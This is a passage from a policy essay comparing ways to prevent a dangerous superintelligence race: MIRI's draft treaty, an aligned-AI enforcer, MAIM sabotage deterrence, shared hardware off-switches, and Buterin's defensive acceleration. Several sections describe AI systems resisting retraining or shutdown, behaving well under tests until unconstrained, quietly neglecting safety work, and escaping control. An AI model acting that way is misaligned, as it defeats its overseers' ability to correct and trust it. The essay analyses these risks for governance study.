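Most proposals for controlling AI by treaty involve much less than a world government. An early one, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), called for a global moratorium on dangerous AI development and borrowed principles from nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and their colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) give a full draft agreement with commentary. They want a halt that would last until superintelligence could be built safely, which they think might take decades.

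The draft limits training by counting the arithmetic operations that a training run uses:

- Above 10²⁴ operations, training is forbidden. This is slightly below the scale of models near the frontier in August 2025, such as DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10²⁴.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴, American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run in writing.
- Below 10²², anyone may train a model without permission.
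- Further training of models that existed before the agreement may not exceed 10²³.

The draft also requires states to move every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips into declared facilities that inspectors can monitor, within 120 days. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. An illegal run on a cluster small enough to stay outside these facilities would be very slow, because 16 H100s at full speed need about a week for 10²² operations and about two years for 10²⁴.

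Training on the small cluster would not stay slow if training methods kept improving. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, it falls by a factor of 100 in a little over four years, so a two-year run on the small cluster would take about a week. The draft therefore also restricts research into more efficient training methods and better AI chips. This restriction is probably its most intrusive part, but without it the limits on chips would have to tighten until they covered ordinary computers.

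A Coalition Technical Body would run the system day to day. Its director-general could change the thresholds at once in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless an Executive Council approved it. At first, the council's only members would be the United States and China. It would act by consensus, and either member could veto the technical body's decisions.

Other states would have much less power. They could recommend amendments, which the council could ignore. Scher and colleagues defend this as reflecting geopolitical reality. By their estimate, if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and if both countries stopped without global enforcement, someone else would probably catch up within a couple of years. So the two leading countries have to agree and then restrain everyone else.

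If one state accuses another of cheating, the accused has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to answer it. The council can order an inspection, and the state must let inspectors in within 24 hours. If the council finds a violation, it can demand more monitoring, require the state to give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend "protective actions". These include cyberattacks on AI projects, the seizure of chips and, as a last resort, military strikes. Any member with credible evidence of an attempt to build superintelligence may take these actions without waiting for the council, which reviews them afterwards. The attacker may not annex territory or try to change the regime, and other members promise not to retaliate.

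A state may leave with 12 months' notice, but during that time it must hand over its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment or make them unusable. After leaving, it could still face protective actions. The draft cites North Korea, which withdrew from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and continued its weapons programme despite sanctions. Scher and colleagues mention stronger safeguards, such as devices that would let the United States and China permanently shut down each other's chip clusters, but leave them out of the draft.

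All of this could work against a small or medium-sized state, but it would work much less well against China and the United States, which run the council. Inspections require consensus, so either country could block an inspection of its own data centres. Either could also prevent the council from finding it in violation. The other would then have to rely on its own intelligence and, in the end, on sabotage or force. Both are nuclear powers, and the one attacked might retaliate despite its promise not to.

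The agreement is therefore not a singleton on the narrow reading, since nobody holds a monopoly of force. It does not fully meet the middle reading either, because the United States and China can veto penalties against themselves. For every other country, it comes close to the middle reading, with those two acting as joint enforcers. Between the two, it is a multipolar arrangement of mutual monitoring backed by threats. On the wide reading, it would be a singleton if it worked, but only for AI.

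MIRI's *Summary* (2026) presents the agreement as a way to avoid war. States that understood the danger might attack anyone trying to build superintelligence, and the agreement would give them other ways to stop such projects. But it would also declare some attacks legitimate, so whether it made war less likely would depend on how reliably states could use it to resolve disputes before anyone attacked.

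The draft also depends on frontier AI continuing to need many specialized chips. It lets existing chips stay in use, which shortens the breakout time, or how long a cheater would need to gain an irreversible advantage. Scher and colleagues say that decommissioning the chips and the factories that make them might lengthen the breakout time to a decade or more, but they judge the cost too high. They rely instead on quick detection and the will to respond.

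An earlier version appeared as *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) fairly criticizes the book for arguing much less fully that a treaty is the best remedy, and should be adopted now, than that the danger is real. Scher and colleagues do compare their plan with alternatives, but they acknowledge that they do not fully defend their claim that developers are failing to solve alignment. Someone more optimistic about alignment might prefer a shorter halt, such as a fixed-term agreement during which a new organization would work out the conditions for resuming development safely.

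### An aligned AI

Bostrom thought in 2005 that a breakthrough in AI might plausibly give one agency a decisive lead, which it could use to stop others from catching up. He returned to the idea at length in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*.

How much a lead matters depends on how fast AI is improving. Suppose one project is six months ahead, as Scher and colleagues estimate the United States is. If AI capability, on some measure, doubled every year, the leader's system would be about 1.4 times as capable as its rival's. If AI systems took over AI research and capability doubled every month, it would be 64 times as capable. These doubling times are invented, but they illustrate how a lead that means little today could come to mean a very large gap in capability. Even then, the leading project would have to disable its rivals before they stole its system or struck back.

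The most important decision would be what goals to give the AI, and very few people might make it. Scher and colleagues think that on current trends perhaps one to ten individuals would control the first aligned superintelligence. The AI would then enforce whatever rules followed from its goals. Bostrom's discreet enforcer, for instance, might stop anyone from building a rival superintelligence and otherwise stay out of politics. He points out that such an AI need not have the faults of large human bureaucracies, such as rigidity and a tendency to expand their own powers. It might even encourage diversity among the societies it protected.

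But alignment has to succeed before the AI takes charge. An AI with the wrong goals would try to stop people from retraining it or switching it off, and it would be powerful enough to succeed. Its makers could try to keep a switch that always worked, but then whoever controlled the switch would be the highest authority, and the AI would only be their instrument. They could also build an AI that was willing to accept correction, but making it willing and ensuring that it stays so is a large part of the alignment problem.

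Developers can test weaker systems first, but Scher and colleagues expect the hardest alignment problems to appear only at levels of capability where humanity could not recover from a failure. Testing a system too weak to take over the world can't show what it would do if it were able to. A stronger system might recognize a test and behave well until it no longer needed to.

The other designs leave more room to correct mistakes. The United States and China could amend the treaty, and citizens might reform a world government or overthrow it. Once in place, an aligned AI might be far more reliable than a treaty or a world government, but its makers would have to get its goals right the first time, and those goals would have to survive every later change the AI made to itself. One design could also follow another. Scher and colleagues suggest that their ban might end after alignment researchers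 had several years of success, perhaps giving way to a single AI project under global monitoring.

| | World government | Treaty body (MIRI draft) | Aligned AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides? | A central government | The United States and China, by consensus | At first the people who set its goals, then the AI |
| Who enforces? | Its own forces | Member states, with help from a technical body | The AI |
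| How does it stop a breakaway? | It disarms the region before it can resist | Inspections, sanctions, sabotage and, as a last resort, strikes | It detects and blocks any rival early |
| What must stay true? | Its forces stay loyal and no region secretly rearms | Both leading powers want the halt, and cheating takes longer than detection and response | Its goals were right at the start and never drift |
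| On which reading is it a singleton? | Narrow | Wide for AI; close to middle for all but the two leading powers | Narrow |

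## The case for deterrence between rival powers

In a dispute between the United States and China, MIRI's draft treaty would leave each side relying on its ability to wreck the other's AI projects. Some strategists think this ability could restrain both sides even without a treaty. Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, made this case in *Superintelligence Strategy* in March 2025. They argued that any great power would threaten to sabotage a rival's AI project rather than let the rival turn a lead in AI into permanent dominance, and that this threat would hold the rival back. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with mutual assured destruction (MAD), the nuclear standoff in which an attack by either side would bring devastating retaliation.

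### Why a state would threaten sabotage

A rival's superintelligence would endanger a state whether or not the rival could control it. A rival that controlled it could develop new weapons faster than anyone else could counter them, and might even overcome other countries' nuclear forces. If the rival couldn't control it, the AI would threaten everyone, including the rival's allies. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics of MAIM, add that promises of restraint would not help. For example, an American promise to use its superintelligence only for peaceful purposes would not reassure Russia.

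They most want to deter "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research and design their successors without human help. Recursion could turn a lead of a few months into an overwhelming one. A developer would also be most likely to lose control during recursion, because people would be supervising very little of the work.

Sabotage is feasible for now because frontier AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres too large and hot to bury easily. Most laboratories have poor security, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. A developer could protect itself against all this, but doing so would slow its research.

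A state would start with espionage and warnings. If its rival pressed on, the state could move to cyberattacks, then covert physical sabotage, and finally open strikes on data centres and their power supplies. Escalating one step at a time would show how seriously the state took the matter and leave time to negotiate.

Hendrycks and his co-authors want states to make the threat of sabotage more predictable. States would discuss the escalation ladder and their red lines in advance, and tie sabotage to specific threats to national security. They would avoid hardening their AI projects in ways that rivals might take for a bid for dominance. They would also begin to verify one another's activities, for instance by tracking where chips are. MAIM can start without a treaty, but its more stable forms would include verification and enforcement.

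A data centre deliberately left vulnerable to a foreign intelligence service may also be open to criminals, who could steal the model and would have no interest in a stable balance of power.

In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney, a researcher at the think tank IAPS, breaks the argument into three claims, with the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur. China would have to expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless (70% likely, by his estimate). It would then have to delay American AI by at least six months (60%). Finally, the United States would have to back down rather than risk a world war (60%). Each probability assumes that the earlier claims hold, so he multiplies them to estimate a chance of about 25% that MAIM slows AI by six months or more. Such a delay would be much less than lasting safety.

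Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, and Delaney both question the first claim, because one state may not be able to gain a decisive lead when China is probably only months behind. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that recursion could widen the gap very quickly. Delaney also doubts that an early superintelligence could disable all of a rival's nuclear weapons, and a few dozen surviving warheads might be enough to deter an attack. If he is right, China has less reason to sabotage American AI, but the world also has less need for MAIM to keep one state from dominating. The world would still need some way to prevent a loss of control.

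### Seeing the danger in time

A state can't respond to a project it doesn't know about. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that reliably observing a rival's progress is harder than MAIM's inventors acknowledge. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr of the RAND Corporation warn in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (2025) that a state with poor intelligence might instead attack too early.

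Even a fairly good intelligence service could raise many false alarms. Suppose a rival makes a bid for dominance in one year out of 20, and the service detects 90% of these bids but raises a false alarm in 5% of the other years. In any year, the chance of a correct alarm is 4.5% and the chance of a false one is 4.75%, so more than half of all alarms would be false. These figures are invented, but the problem arises whenever real bids are rare.

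Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility between states makes conflict more likely, but they say this is true of any race to superintelligence and that states can reduce the danger by being more transparent with one another. This answers the charge that MAIM creates the problem. It does not show that deterrence would be reliable before states became more transparent, and a state with a secret lead would have the least reason to become so.

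Good espionage would not be enough either, because a government also has to predict what a new technology will do. Delaney notes that influential people in China seem more likely than their American counterparts to doubt that large language models will lead to superintelligence. If the doubters were wrong, the Chinese government might fail to act even if its spies reported American progress accurately.

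The threat also needs a trigger. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* describes deterrence as a clearly communicated red line and a credible commitment to penalise whoever crosses it, and concludes that MAIM does not meet the conditions for success. Recursion is the obvious red line, but AI may take over research too gradually to mark a clear line. Delaney points out that the United States could also expand its data centres and training runs in steps too small to provoke an attack.

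Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a huge fleet of AI systems designing the next generation without human help would clearly cross the line. They also argue that a red line doesn't have to be precise. Nobody knows exactly how destructive a cyberattack on American infrastructure would have to be to provoke a nuclear response, yet rivals seem reluctant to test that limit. States could clarify their limits through regular talks or, if talks failed, through early and limited sabotage.

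Deterrence can work without a precise threshold. In the power grid example, the doubt is mainly about how the United States would respond, since everyone would notice if the grid went down. But with recursion, the two sides might disagree about whether anything had happened. A government that believed its systems were only assisting human researchers would regard an attack as unprovoked.

A rival may also have too little time to respond. David Abecassis, who worked on MIRI's draft treaty, argues that recursion, in which AI systems develop better AI systems, might produce superintelligence within days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections put it at months or years, and that monitoring could support earlier red lines if that still left too little time. But an earlier red line would forbid more ordinary AI research, and it would be harder to persuade a rival that crossing it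 justifies sabotage.

Very slow progress would weaken MAIM too. Delaney observes that China might then expect to catch up, perhaps by stealing American models, and see no need to risk attacking. MAIM therefore works best if AI advances slowly enough for rivals to notice but fast enough to frighten them.

### The prize and the penalty

Suppose a government does notice the threat and has to decide whether to race anyway. Let *p* be its chance of building superintelligence despite sabotage, *B* the value it places on succeeding, and *C* what it loses by trying and failing, compared with not trying. Racing looks worthwhile if

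*pB* > (1 − *p*)*C*.

An attempt with a 10% chance of success is worthwhile only if the prize is worth more than nine times the loss from failure. If sabotage cut the chance to 1%, the prize would have to be worth more than 99 times the loss.

A very large prize for winning the race would make deterrence harder, particularly for leaders who thought their own engineers could control the AI. Some critics go further and say that the prize could be practically infinite, so that no finite penalty would deter anyone. That claim is too strong, because a government that raced might lose control of the AI and be destroyed by it, and no real government accepts every gamble that offers a tiny chance of enormous gain.

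Rehman and colleagues make a more damaging point about *C*. A state loses its AI programme whether it gives in to the threat or defies it and suffers sabotage, so the extra penalty for defiance may be small. Under MAD, by contrast, a state that attacks risks losing cities it would otherwise keep.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM would be useful even if it failed to stop the race. The threat could steer a rival away from recursion and towards less risky methods. It would also slow the rival by forcing it to spend money on protection. If the rival hardened its project and refused to negotiate, others would know its intentions and could "justifiably consider sober next steps". They do not believe that a state expecting this response would continue at all costs.

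Sabotage can slow a rival's AI project without deterring the rival from continuing, though. If it only delays the work, it has to go on for as long as the rival keeps trying. To make defiance much worse for the rival than compliance, the saboteur would have to threaten things the rival values more than its AI, and such a threat could lead to war. A state may therefore have no attack that is both severe enough to deter and safe enough for the threat to be credible.

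A country might retaliate if its AI infrastructure were attacked. Delaney thinks China would fear this, especially if the United States had publicly promised a severe response to any strike on American soil. AI infrastructure is also closely tied to the economy and the armed forces, so an attack could look more aggressive than the attacker intended. Building data centres far from cities and military bases would reduce this danger but not remove it.

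Rehman and colleagues call the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this description fits the bid for total dominance, and that sabotage would be self-defence. They expect attitudes to change as governments come to understand superintelligence, and note that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930 but later became normal strategy. But both governments would have to change their minds before the first serious attack, because if only the attacker had done so, the victim would see the attack as an act of war.

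Wildeford and Delaney had also objected that an AI project's saboteurs might be hard to identify, whereas MAD depends on knowing whom to punish. Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM does not need this, because sabotage stops a project directly, whoever carries it out. That is true of the physical effect, but states are also supposed to use the ladder to signal growing alarm, and an anonymous attack is a very poor signal. The victim might take it for an accident or blame the wrong country. An attacker that reveals itself can send a clear warning, but it then has to face the victim's response.

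Some researchers at RAND would rather reduce the fear that drives states to attack. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience as an alternative to threats of preventive war. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also seeks to deter conflict, but by making the AI ecosystem more resilient. This is close to the opposite of MAIM, which works only while AI projects remain vulnerable. A state that expects to survive its rival's breakthrough has less reason to strike first. But being able to withstand a rival's weapons might not be enough for a country to survive an AI that nobody controls.

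### Sharing the off-switch

Multi-sovereign deterrence is an attempt to build the threat into an institution. Member states would set up an international body to concentrate most frontier compute in a few closely monitored facilities and develop safe AI there. The body could cut off a member that broke the rules, first from the most advanced models and eventually from general computing. Member states would also share remote off-switches for the hardware, which a large enough minority could use. The threshold might be 30% of members or higher. As a last resort, a state with the means could attack a facility by itself, so the facilities would be in remote places.

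The design responds to a weakness of ordinary MAIM, which mainly involves monitoring the development of AI and covers much less of how states use the systems they already have. Two states with equally good AI could still race to automate their industries and armies, and each would be under pressure to remove human supervisors who slowed things down. An international body that monitored what the AI was doing could relieve some of that pressure.

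MIRI's draft gives the United States and China a veto, but under the minority rule neither could block a shutdown that enough other members wanted. The rule would also guard against a single government acting on a mistake.

Suppose there are ten members, each with an independent 5% chance in a given year of wrongly wanting a shutdown. If any one of them could act alone, the chance of a mistaken shutdown would be 40%. If three had to agree, it would be about 1%. Suppose also each member has a 70% chance of recognizing a real danger. At least three of the ten would recognize it more than 99% of the time, while all ten would recognize it only about 3% of the time. The results would be worse if the members relied on the same intelligence.

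But the switches would work only on hardware that had them. A great power that made its own chips could leave them out, or find a way to disable them before it broke away. The other members would then have to attack its data centres, as under MAIM, with the same risk of retaliation. The great power would also have to agree to join, which would mean giving up most of its frontier compute.

If every power joined and the switches were reliable, the arrangement would come close to the assured enforcement that the middle reading of "singleton" requires, even though no member would have a monopoly of force. Members could also switch off the central body, which would protect them if someone captured it. That protection would fail if the body found a way around the switches, and it might, because it would run the most capable AI in the world.

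### The nuclear record

Since August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb, at least two rival states have had nuclear weapons, and none has used them in war. This is the most important evidence that rivals can restrain one another without an authority above them. It is weaker than it looks, because 77 years is a short time to measure a small annual risk.

| Constant yearly risk of nuclear war | Chance of peace from 1949 to 2026 | Chance of peace over the next 10 years | Chance of peace over the next 100 years |
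|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 93% | 99% | 90% |
| 1% | 46% | 90% | 37% |
| 2% | 21% | 82% | 13% |
| 5% | 2% | 60% | 0.6% |

The record makes a 5% yearly risk of nuclear war hard to believe, but it does little to distinguish 1% from 0.1%. Someone who began by thinking those two figures equally likely, and ruled out all others, should now give 0.1% a probability of about two-thirds. The difference matters because, over the next century, a yearly risk of 0.1% makes nuclear war unlikely, while 1% makes it more likely than not. The record also could not include a war that killed everyone, since no one would be left to observe it.

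Several close calls suggest that luck helped prevent nuclear war. During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, American warships dropped practice depth charges near a Soviet submarine without knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. In 1979 a training program made American warning computers show a large Soviet attack. In 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported American missile launches, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the report a false alarm. In 1995 Russian radar operators briefly mistook a Norwegian research rocket for a possible attack.

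President Kennedy later said he had put the odds of war over Cuba at between one in three and even. If he was right, that crisis alone carried as much risk as 77 years at a constant 0.5 to 0.9% a year. The careers charity 80,000 Hours puts the chance of a nuclear war in the next hundred years at around 20 to 50%, or about 0.2 to 0.7% a year if spread evenly, not counting any extra danger from advanced AI. Such estimates rest heavily on judgement, and they include wars that civilization would survive, so the risk of a final catastrophe is lower.

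MAIM might work less well than nuclear deterrence has, because it would require states to attack their rivals if the threat of sabotage failed to deter them, perhaps many times. Nuclear rivals have usually avoided attacking each other, and MAD succeeds when nobody attacks. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts to disrupt Iran's nuclear programme, but Iran had no nuclear weapons to respond with, whereas the United States, China and Russia all have them.

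### What deterrence can't reach

Threats would not deter the people Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", who would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves. States could threaten any government that sheltered such people, but that government might not know they were there. This problem gets worse if dangerous AI becomes cheaper to build. At the rate of improvement in training methods that Scher and colleagues cite, a project that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 400 in five years, and a foreign power would find it much harder to locate and sabotage.

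A threat also cannot prevent an accident by a developer that believes its system is safe. MAIM could help indirectly by keeping states away from recursion, where Hendrycks and Khoja think a loss of control is most likely. It would not help if a project went wrong before reaching the red line, or if several governments cautiously built a system together and misunderstood its goals. An AI that had already escaped might not respond to threats.

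Deterrence also becomes harder as more states gain the ability to build dangerous AI, and slowing the leaders would give them time to do so. If each pair of rivals had an independent 0.1% chance per year of going to war over AI, the yearly chance of at least one such war would be 0.1% with two rivals and about 1% with five, since five rivals form ten pairs. Weaker states could add to the danger. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that Russia might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' AI or stealing their best models.

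Hendrycks and Khoja, who defend MAIM, hope it can hold off destabilizing projects "for some years", until states can move to a form of deterrence that they can verify. A considerable yearly risk is easier to accept over such a short period. A regime with a 2% yearly chance of causing a catastrophic war would have an 82% chance of lasting ten years without one, but only a 13% chance of lasting a century. It might be worth having for ten years if the alternative were an uncontrolled race.

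Hendrycks and Khoja think deterrence could lead states towards verification. Governments rarely accept intrusive monitoring without a strong reason, and the fear of sabotage might provide one. A state that wanted to protect its data centres from attack could let its rivals check that it was not attempting recursion. Delaney thinks verification is crucial to whether a MAIM regime lasts, because a state that can't tell whether its rivals are complying will be tempted to break out before they do.

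## The case for defence strong enough that no one has to rule

Other writers want defences strong enough that most attacks fail no matter who launches them, rather than relying on the threat of sabotage. If an engineered virus died out after a few infections, and a hacking AI found no flaws to exploit, nobody would need the power to decide who may run a laboratory or a data centre. Dangerous technology would then be a much weaker reason for the intrusive policing and global governance that Bostrom describes.

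### Defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, proposed "defensive acceleration", or d/acc, in 2023. In an update, *d/acc* (2025), he describes the aim as shifting the offence–defence balance towards defence without giving more power to central authorities. That balance is how much an attacker must spend to succeed, compared with what a defender must spend to stop the attack. He wants faster progress in four areas:

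- **Biology:** air filters, cheap devices that detect a virus in a room or a breath, and vaccines that any modern medical facility could make from open instructions.
- **Computer security:** formal verification, which proves mathematically that a program meets its specification, and sandboxing, which confines a program so that a fault in it can't spread.
- **Information:** prediction markets, and tools such as Community Notes, which adds corrections to social media posts when users of differing politics agree on them.
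- **Physical protection:** solar power, batteries and other infrastructure that lets communities survive when supply chains fail.

Buterin believes free societies do best where defence is easy, as in mountainous Switzerland. He expects constant danger where attack is easy, until a protector takes charge and then keeps power permanently.

He also thinks central authorities are often the source of the risk. He cites Covid, where governments funded research that may have started the pandemic and the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that the virus was airborne. A central surveillance system would be an obvious target for a hostile AI to capture. If a single dominant AI turned out to be misaligned, nobody would have the means to resist it.

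Most respondents to Buterin's Twitter polls preferred delaying advanced AI by a decade to letting one group monopolize it, in all nine comparisons. However, *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism* (Nielsen, 2023) points out that Buterin's followers tend to want alternatives to state-run currency, so their distrust of central power is no surprise.

Buterin accepts that defences may not be ready in time, and *d/acc* proposes two stopgaps. The first is legal liability, which could extend to the owners of equipment that an AI hijacks to cause a catastrophe, giving them a reason to secure it. The second is a way to cut the world's compute by 90 to 99% for a year or two. Industrial AI chips would stop working unless three international bodies all signed a fresh authorization each week. The signatures would cover every chip or none, so no government could exempt its own army.

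This second proposal fits awkwardly with the rest of his view, because any one of the three bodies could shut down most of the world's AI by refusing to sign. If nobody could tamper with the chips, the bodies would have the assured enforcement that the middle reading of "singleton" requires, though they could only stop AI, not direct it. Buterin regards the proposal as temporary, since he expects that in about five years a laptop will be able to do what a supercomputer does now. In the longer term, he still hopes for what *Vitalik Buterin on Human Agency in the AI Era* (Buterin, Dew and Pande, 2026) calls "sanctuary technology", which keeps people safe without taking away their freedom.

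### Why equal growth can help attackers first and defenders later

AI will help attackers as well as defenders, but the two effects might not cancel out. Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe showed why in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019). In their models of ground invasions and cyberattacks, equal growth in investment favours attack when both sides are spending little and defence when both are spending a lot.

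In an invasion, a small defending army can't guard a long border, so the attacker can concentrate its troops at a gap. As both armies grow, the defender eventually covers the whole border, and the attacker can fit only so many troops into any one stretch.

For a simple version of the cyber case, suppose a program has ten flaws. The attacker and the defender search for them separately, and one unit of effort gives either side a 50% chance of finding any given flaw. The defender repairs whatever it finds. The attacker gets in if it finds at least one flaw that the defender missed. If each side finds a given flaw with probability *p*, the chance of a successful attack is

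1 − (1 − *p*(1 − *p*))¹⁰.

| Effort by each side | Chance that a side finds a given flaw | Chance that the attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 units | 0.7% | 7% |
| 0.1 units | 7% | 48% |
| 1 unit | 50% | 94% |
| 3 units | 88% | 69% |
| 5 units | 97% | 26% |
| 10 units | 99.9% | 1% |

At first, extra effort mostly helps the attacker, who needs to find only one flaw, while the defender still misses most of them. Later, the defender finds nearly all the flaws, leaving little to exploit.

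At the bottom of the table, the attacker's chance of success halves each time both sides add a unit of effort. If these chances were yearly risks and both sides added a unit every year, the total risk from the tenth unit onwards would be only about 2%. The danger would then fall fast enough for durable security without anyone being in charge.

The result assumes that the defender keeps up with the attacker, installs its repairs, and faces a fixed number of flaws, but new software brings new flaws. An attacker may also have many targets. With a 1% chance of success against each of 1,000 separate systems, it will almost certainly break into at least one. A society can tolerate that if the targets are shop websites, but not if they are laboratories full of lethal viruses. Even if defence wins in the end, a world that starts near the top of the table has to get through the worst part first. We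 can only find out where real defenders are on the curve by measuring.

In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Buterin is optimistic about software security in the long run. He expects developers to use AI to find the bugs in their code before they release it. Some flaws will remain because people find it hard to say exactly what they want a program to do, but he thinks this matters much less for the small systems that keep people alive. He admits he is more hopeful than most security experts.

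### Resilience instead of nonproliferation

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reach a similar position in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), though they expect much less dramatic change than Buterin does. They oppose nonproliferation, policies that try to keep powerful AI in a few hands. They argue that enforcement would become increasingly oppressive because the knowledge needed to build such AI is already widespread and the cost keeps falling. Concentrating AI in a few organizations would also create single points of failure.

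Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that developers can prevent misuse by building safeguards into the model. An AI asked to write a persuasive email can't determine whether it is for marketing or fraud. Email providers and browsers are better placed to stop the fraud because they can detect suspicious links or floods of identical messages. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want governments to invest in resilience, society's ability to limit harm and recover from it.

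This argument is strong for fraud and other harms that a society can survive and learn from, but weaker for a catastrophe that leaves nobody to recover. It also relies on the expectation that AI will take decades to transform the economy because organizations are slow to change how they work. If that is wrong, defenders will have much less time to adapt.

*Multipolar AI is Underrated*, an essay from the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that funds work on emerging technologies, applies the same idea to software design. Its example is seL4, the core of an operating system, which gives each component only the access it needs. Mathematical proofs show that the components stay isolated, so an intruder who breaks into one component doesn't gain control of the others. Autonomous vehicles using seL4 withstood attack in a challenge run by DARPA, the US military's research agency.

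The essay similarly argues that a single organization in control of AI would attract ruthless people who wanted its power, and would have fewer outsiders testing its systems for deception. It concedes that a world of many powers could give many people the means to attack civilization. It claims only that such a world deserves more attention and might be the lesser evil.

Other pluralists put the burden of proof on those who want a single world authority. They point out that past technologies, from the printing press to the internet, spread widely and did more good than harm, while some of the worst disasters of the twentieth century came from governments with too much power. This history is a good reason to fear such an authority, but nobody has yet tested a plural society against a technology that could kill everyone.

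### Abundance as a reason to agree

Rivals might also have less reason to fight if AI made them rich. The engineer Eric Drexler argues that AI could expand production so much that each side would gain far more from a secure share than from trying to take everything.

Suppose two rival states each have an economy of 50 units, and each values every doubling of its wealth equally. Without growth, conquest would double the winner's wealth, and cooperation would add nothing. But if AI is about to raise the combined total from 100 to 10,000, a state that peacefully takes half would have 5,000, a gain of about 6.6 doublings, while one that takes everything would gain about 7.6. Even if the loser stayed as rich as it is today, fighting would be worthwhile only if the chance of victory were above 87%. If defeat meant ruin, the chance would have to be higher still.

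But states also care about relative power, and may fear that a rich rival will attack them later. Drexler proposes using the same productive capacity for defence. Rivals that could build almost anything quickly could agree to build defensive systems on a huge scale, making each safer but no more threatening. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he adds that a world with enough highly capable AI working on its security could withstand a misaligned superintelligence that appeared later.

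Factories able to produce defences so quickly could also produce weapons, so each side would need to see what the other was building, and the defences would have to be hard to use for attack. Even a missile shield can aid an attack, because a state that can block retaliation can more safely strike first. If Drexler is right, rivals have a strong motive to agree, but their agreement would still have to hold through the years before the defences were complete.

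### Every domain, and in time

Defence can replace a central authority only if it wins in every domain where an attack could destroy civilization and is in place before the attack spreads.

The first condition means that the weakest domain largely determines the risk. If three domains each carry a 0.01% yearly risk of catastrophe and a fourth carries 1%, the total is about 1%, and perfecting defence in the first three would barely reduce it. Nuclear weapons may be the weak domain. Buterin's main proposal for nuclear war is resilient infrastructure, because he expects broken supply chains to kill more people than the explosions. Resilient infrastructure might help humanity survive a nuclear war, but it would not prevent one.

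The case for defence is more hopeful in biology. *My response to AI 2027* suggests that better air quality could cut the transmission of airborne diseases by a factor of 4, rapid testing and quarantine by 3, and modestly stronger immune defences by 1.5, for a combined factor of 18. One person with measles infects about 12 to 18 others in a population without immunity, so an 18-fold cut would bring that number to 1 or below, and outbreaks would die out. A tenfold cut, at the low end of Buterin's range, would leave it above 1.

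The protection also has to be almost everywhere. If half of all transmission happened in places without these measures, someone with a disease that normally spreads to 15 others would still infect about 8. Clean air in one building does little for the people next door, so someone has to fund it or require it widely. National and local governments could do that without a world government, but they would all have to do it reasonably well.

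The second condition is speed. If an outbreak starts with 100 people and doubles every three days, it reaches about 100,000 people in a month and 100 million in two. A vaccine that takes two months may come too late, but filters that are already running would slow the disease from the first day.

Buterin was replying to *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others in which a misaligned AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons in 2030. He objects that in the scenario the leading AI becomes almost godlike while everyone else's defences hardly improve. If the strongest AI could cover the world in factories by 2030, he argues, the second strongest could fit buildings with sensors and filters. The defences would not have to be perfect, because an AI that already had a lot to lose might not attack if there was a good chance the attack would partly fail.

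But he names three preconditions. The leading AI must not control physical security everywhere, it must not be able to hack every other defence at once, and it must not persuade people that they don't need to protect themselves. Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, thinks these conditions would probably not be met. In his scenario nobody has learned to make AI loyal, so the AI systems that people ask to build the defences would be misaligned too. Those systems could fund impressive safety projects while neglecting the few that would stop them. An honest AI six months behind the leading one might also come too late.

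Tom Davidson, an AI researcher, replied in the same discussion that six months might not matter much, since both a takeover and the defences against it would require years of physical construction. Eliezer Yudkowsky doubted that defenders would act early. He asked why nobody had built an AI to talk people out of AI-induced psychosis before the problem appeared.

Kokotajlo has the stronger argument if one misaligned AI gets far ahead. Buterin largely agrees, since he says defence is unrealistic in that case, so he wants AI to spread widely enough to keep a balance of power. His plan therefore needs several developers to stay close in capability, and at least one of them to have an AI it can trust. Kokotajlo shares Buterin's worry about a single dominant AI, but he would prefer international coordination of AI development, which he thinks could work even if attack generally beats defence.

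Buterin sums up his approach as "armor the sheep" rather than "hunt down all the wolves". Kokotajlo replies that the police hunt murderers because giving everyone body armour isn't practical. Both methods are useful, but if safety depends on catching every attacker, Bostrom's argument for near-perfect policing applies again.

### Nielsen's recipes for ruin

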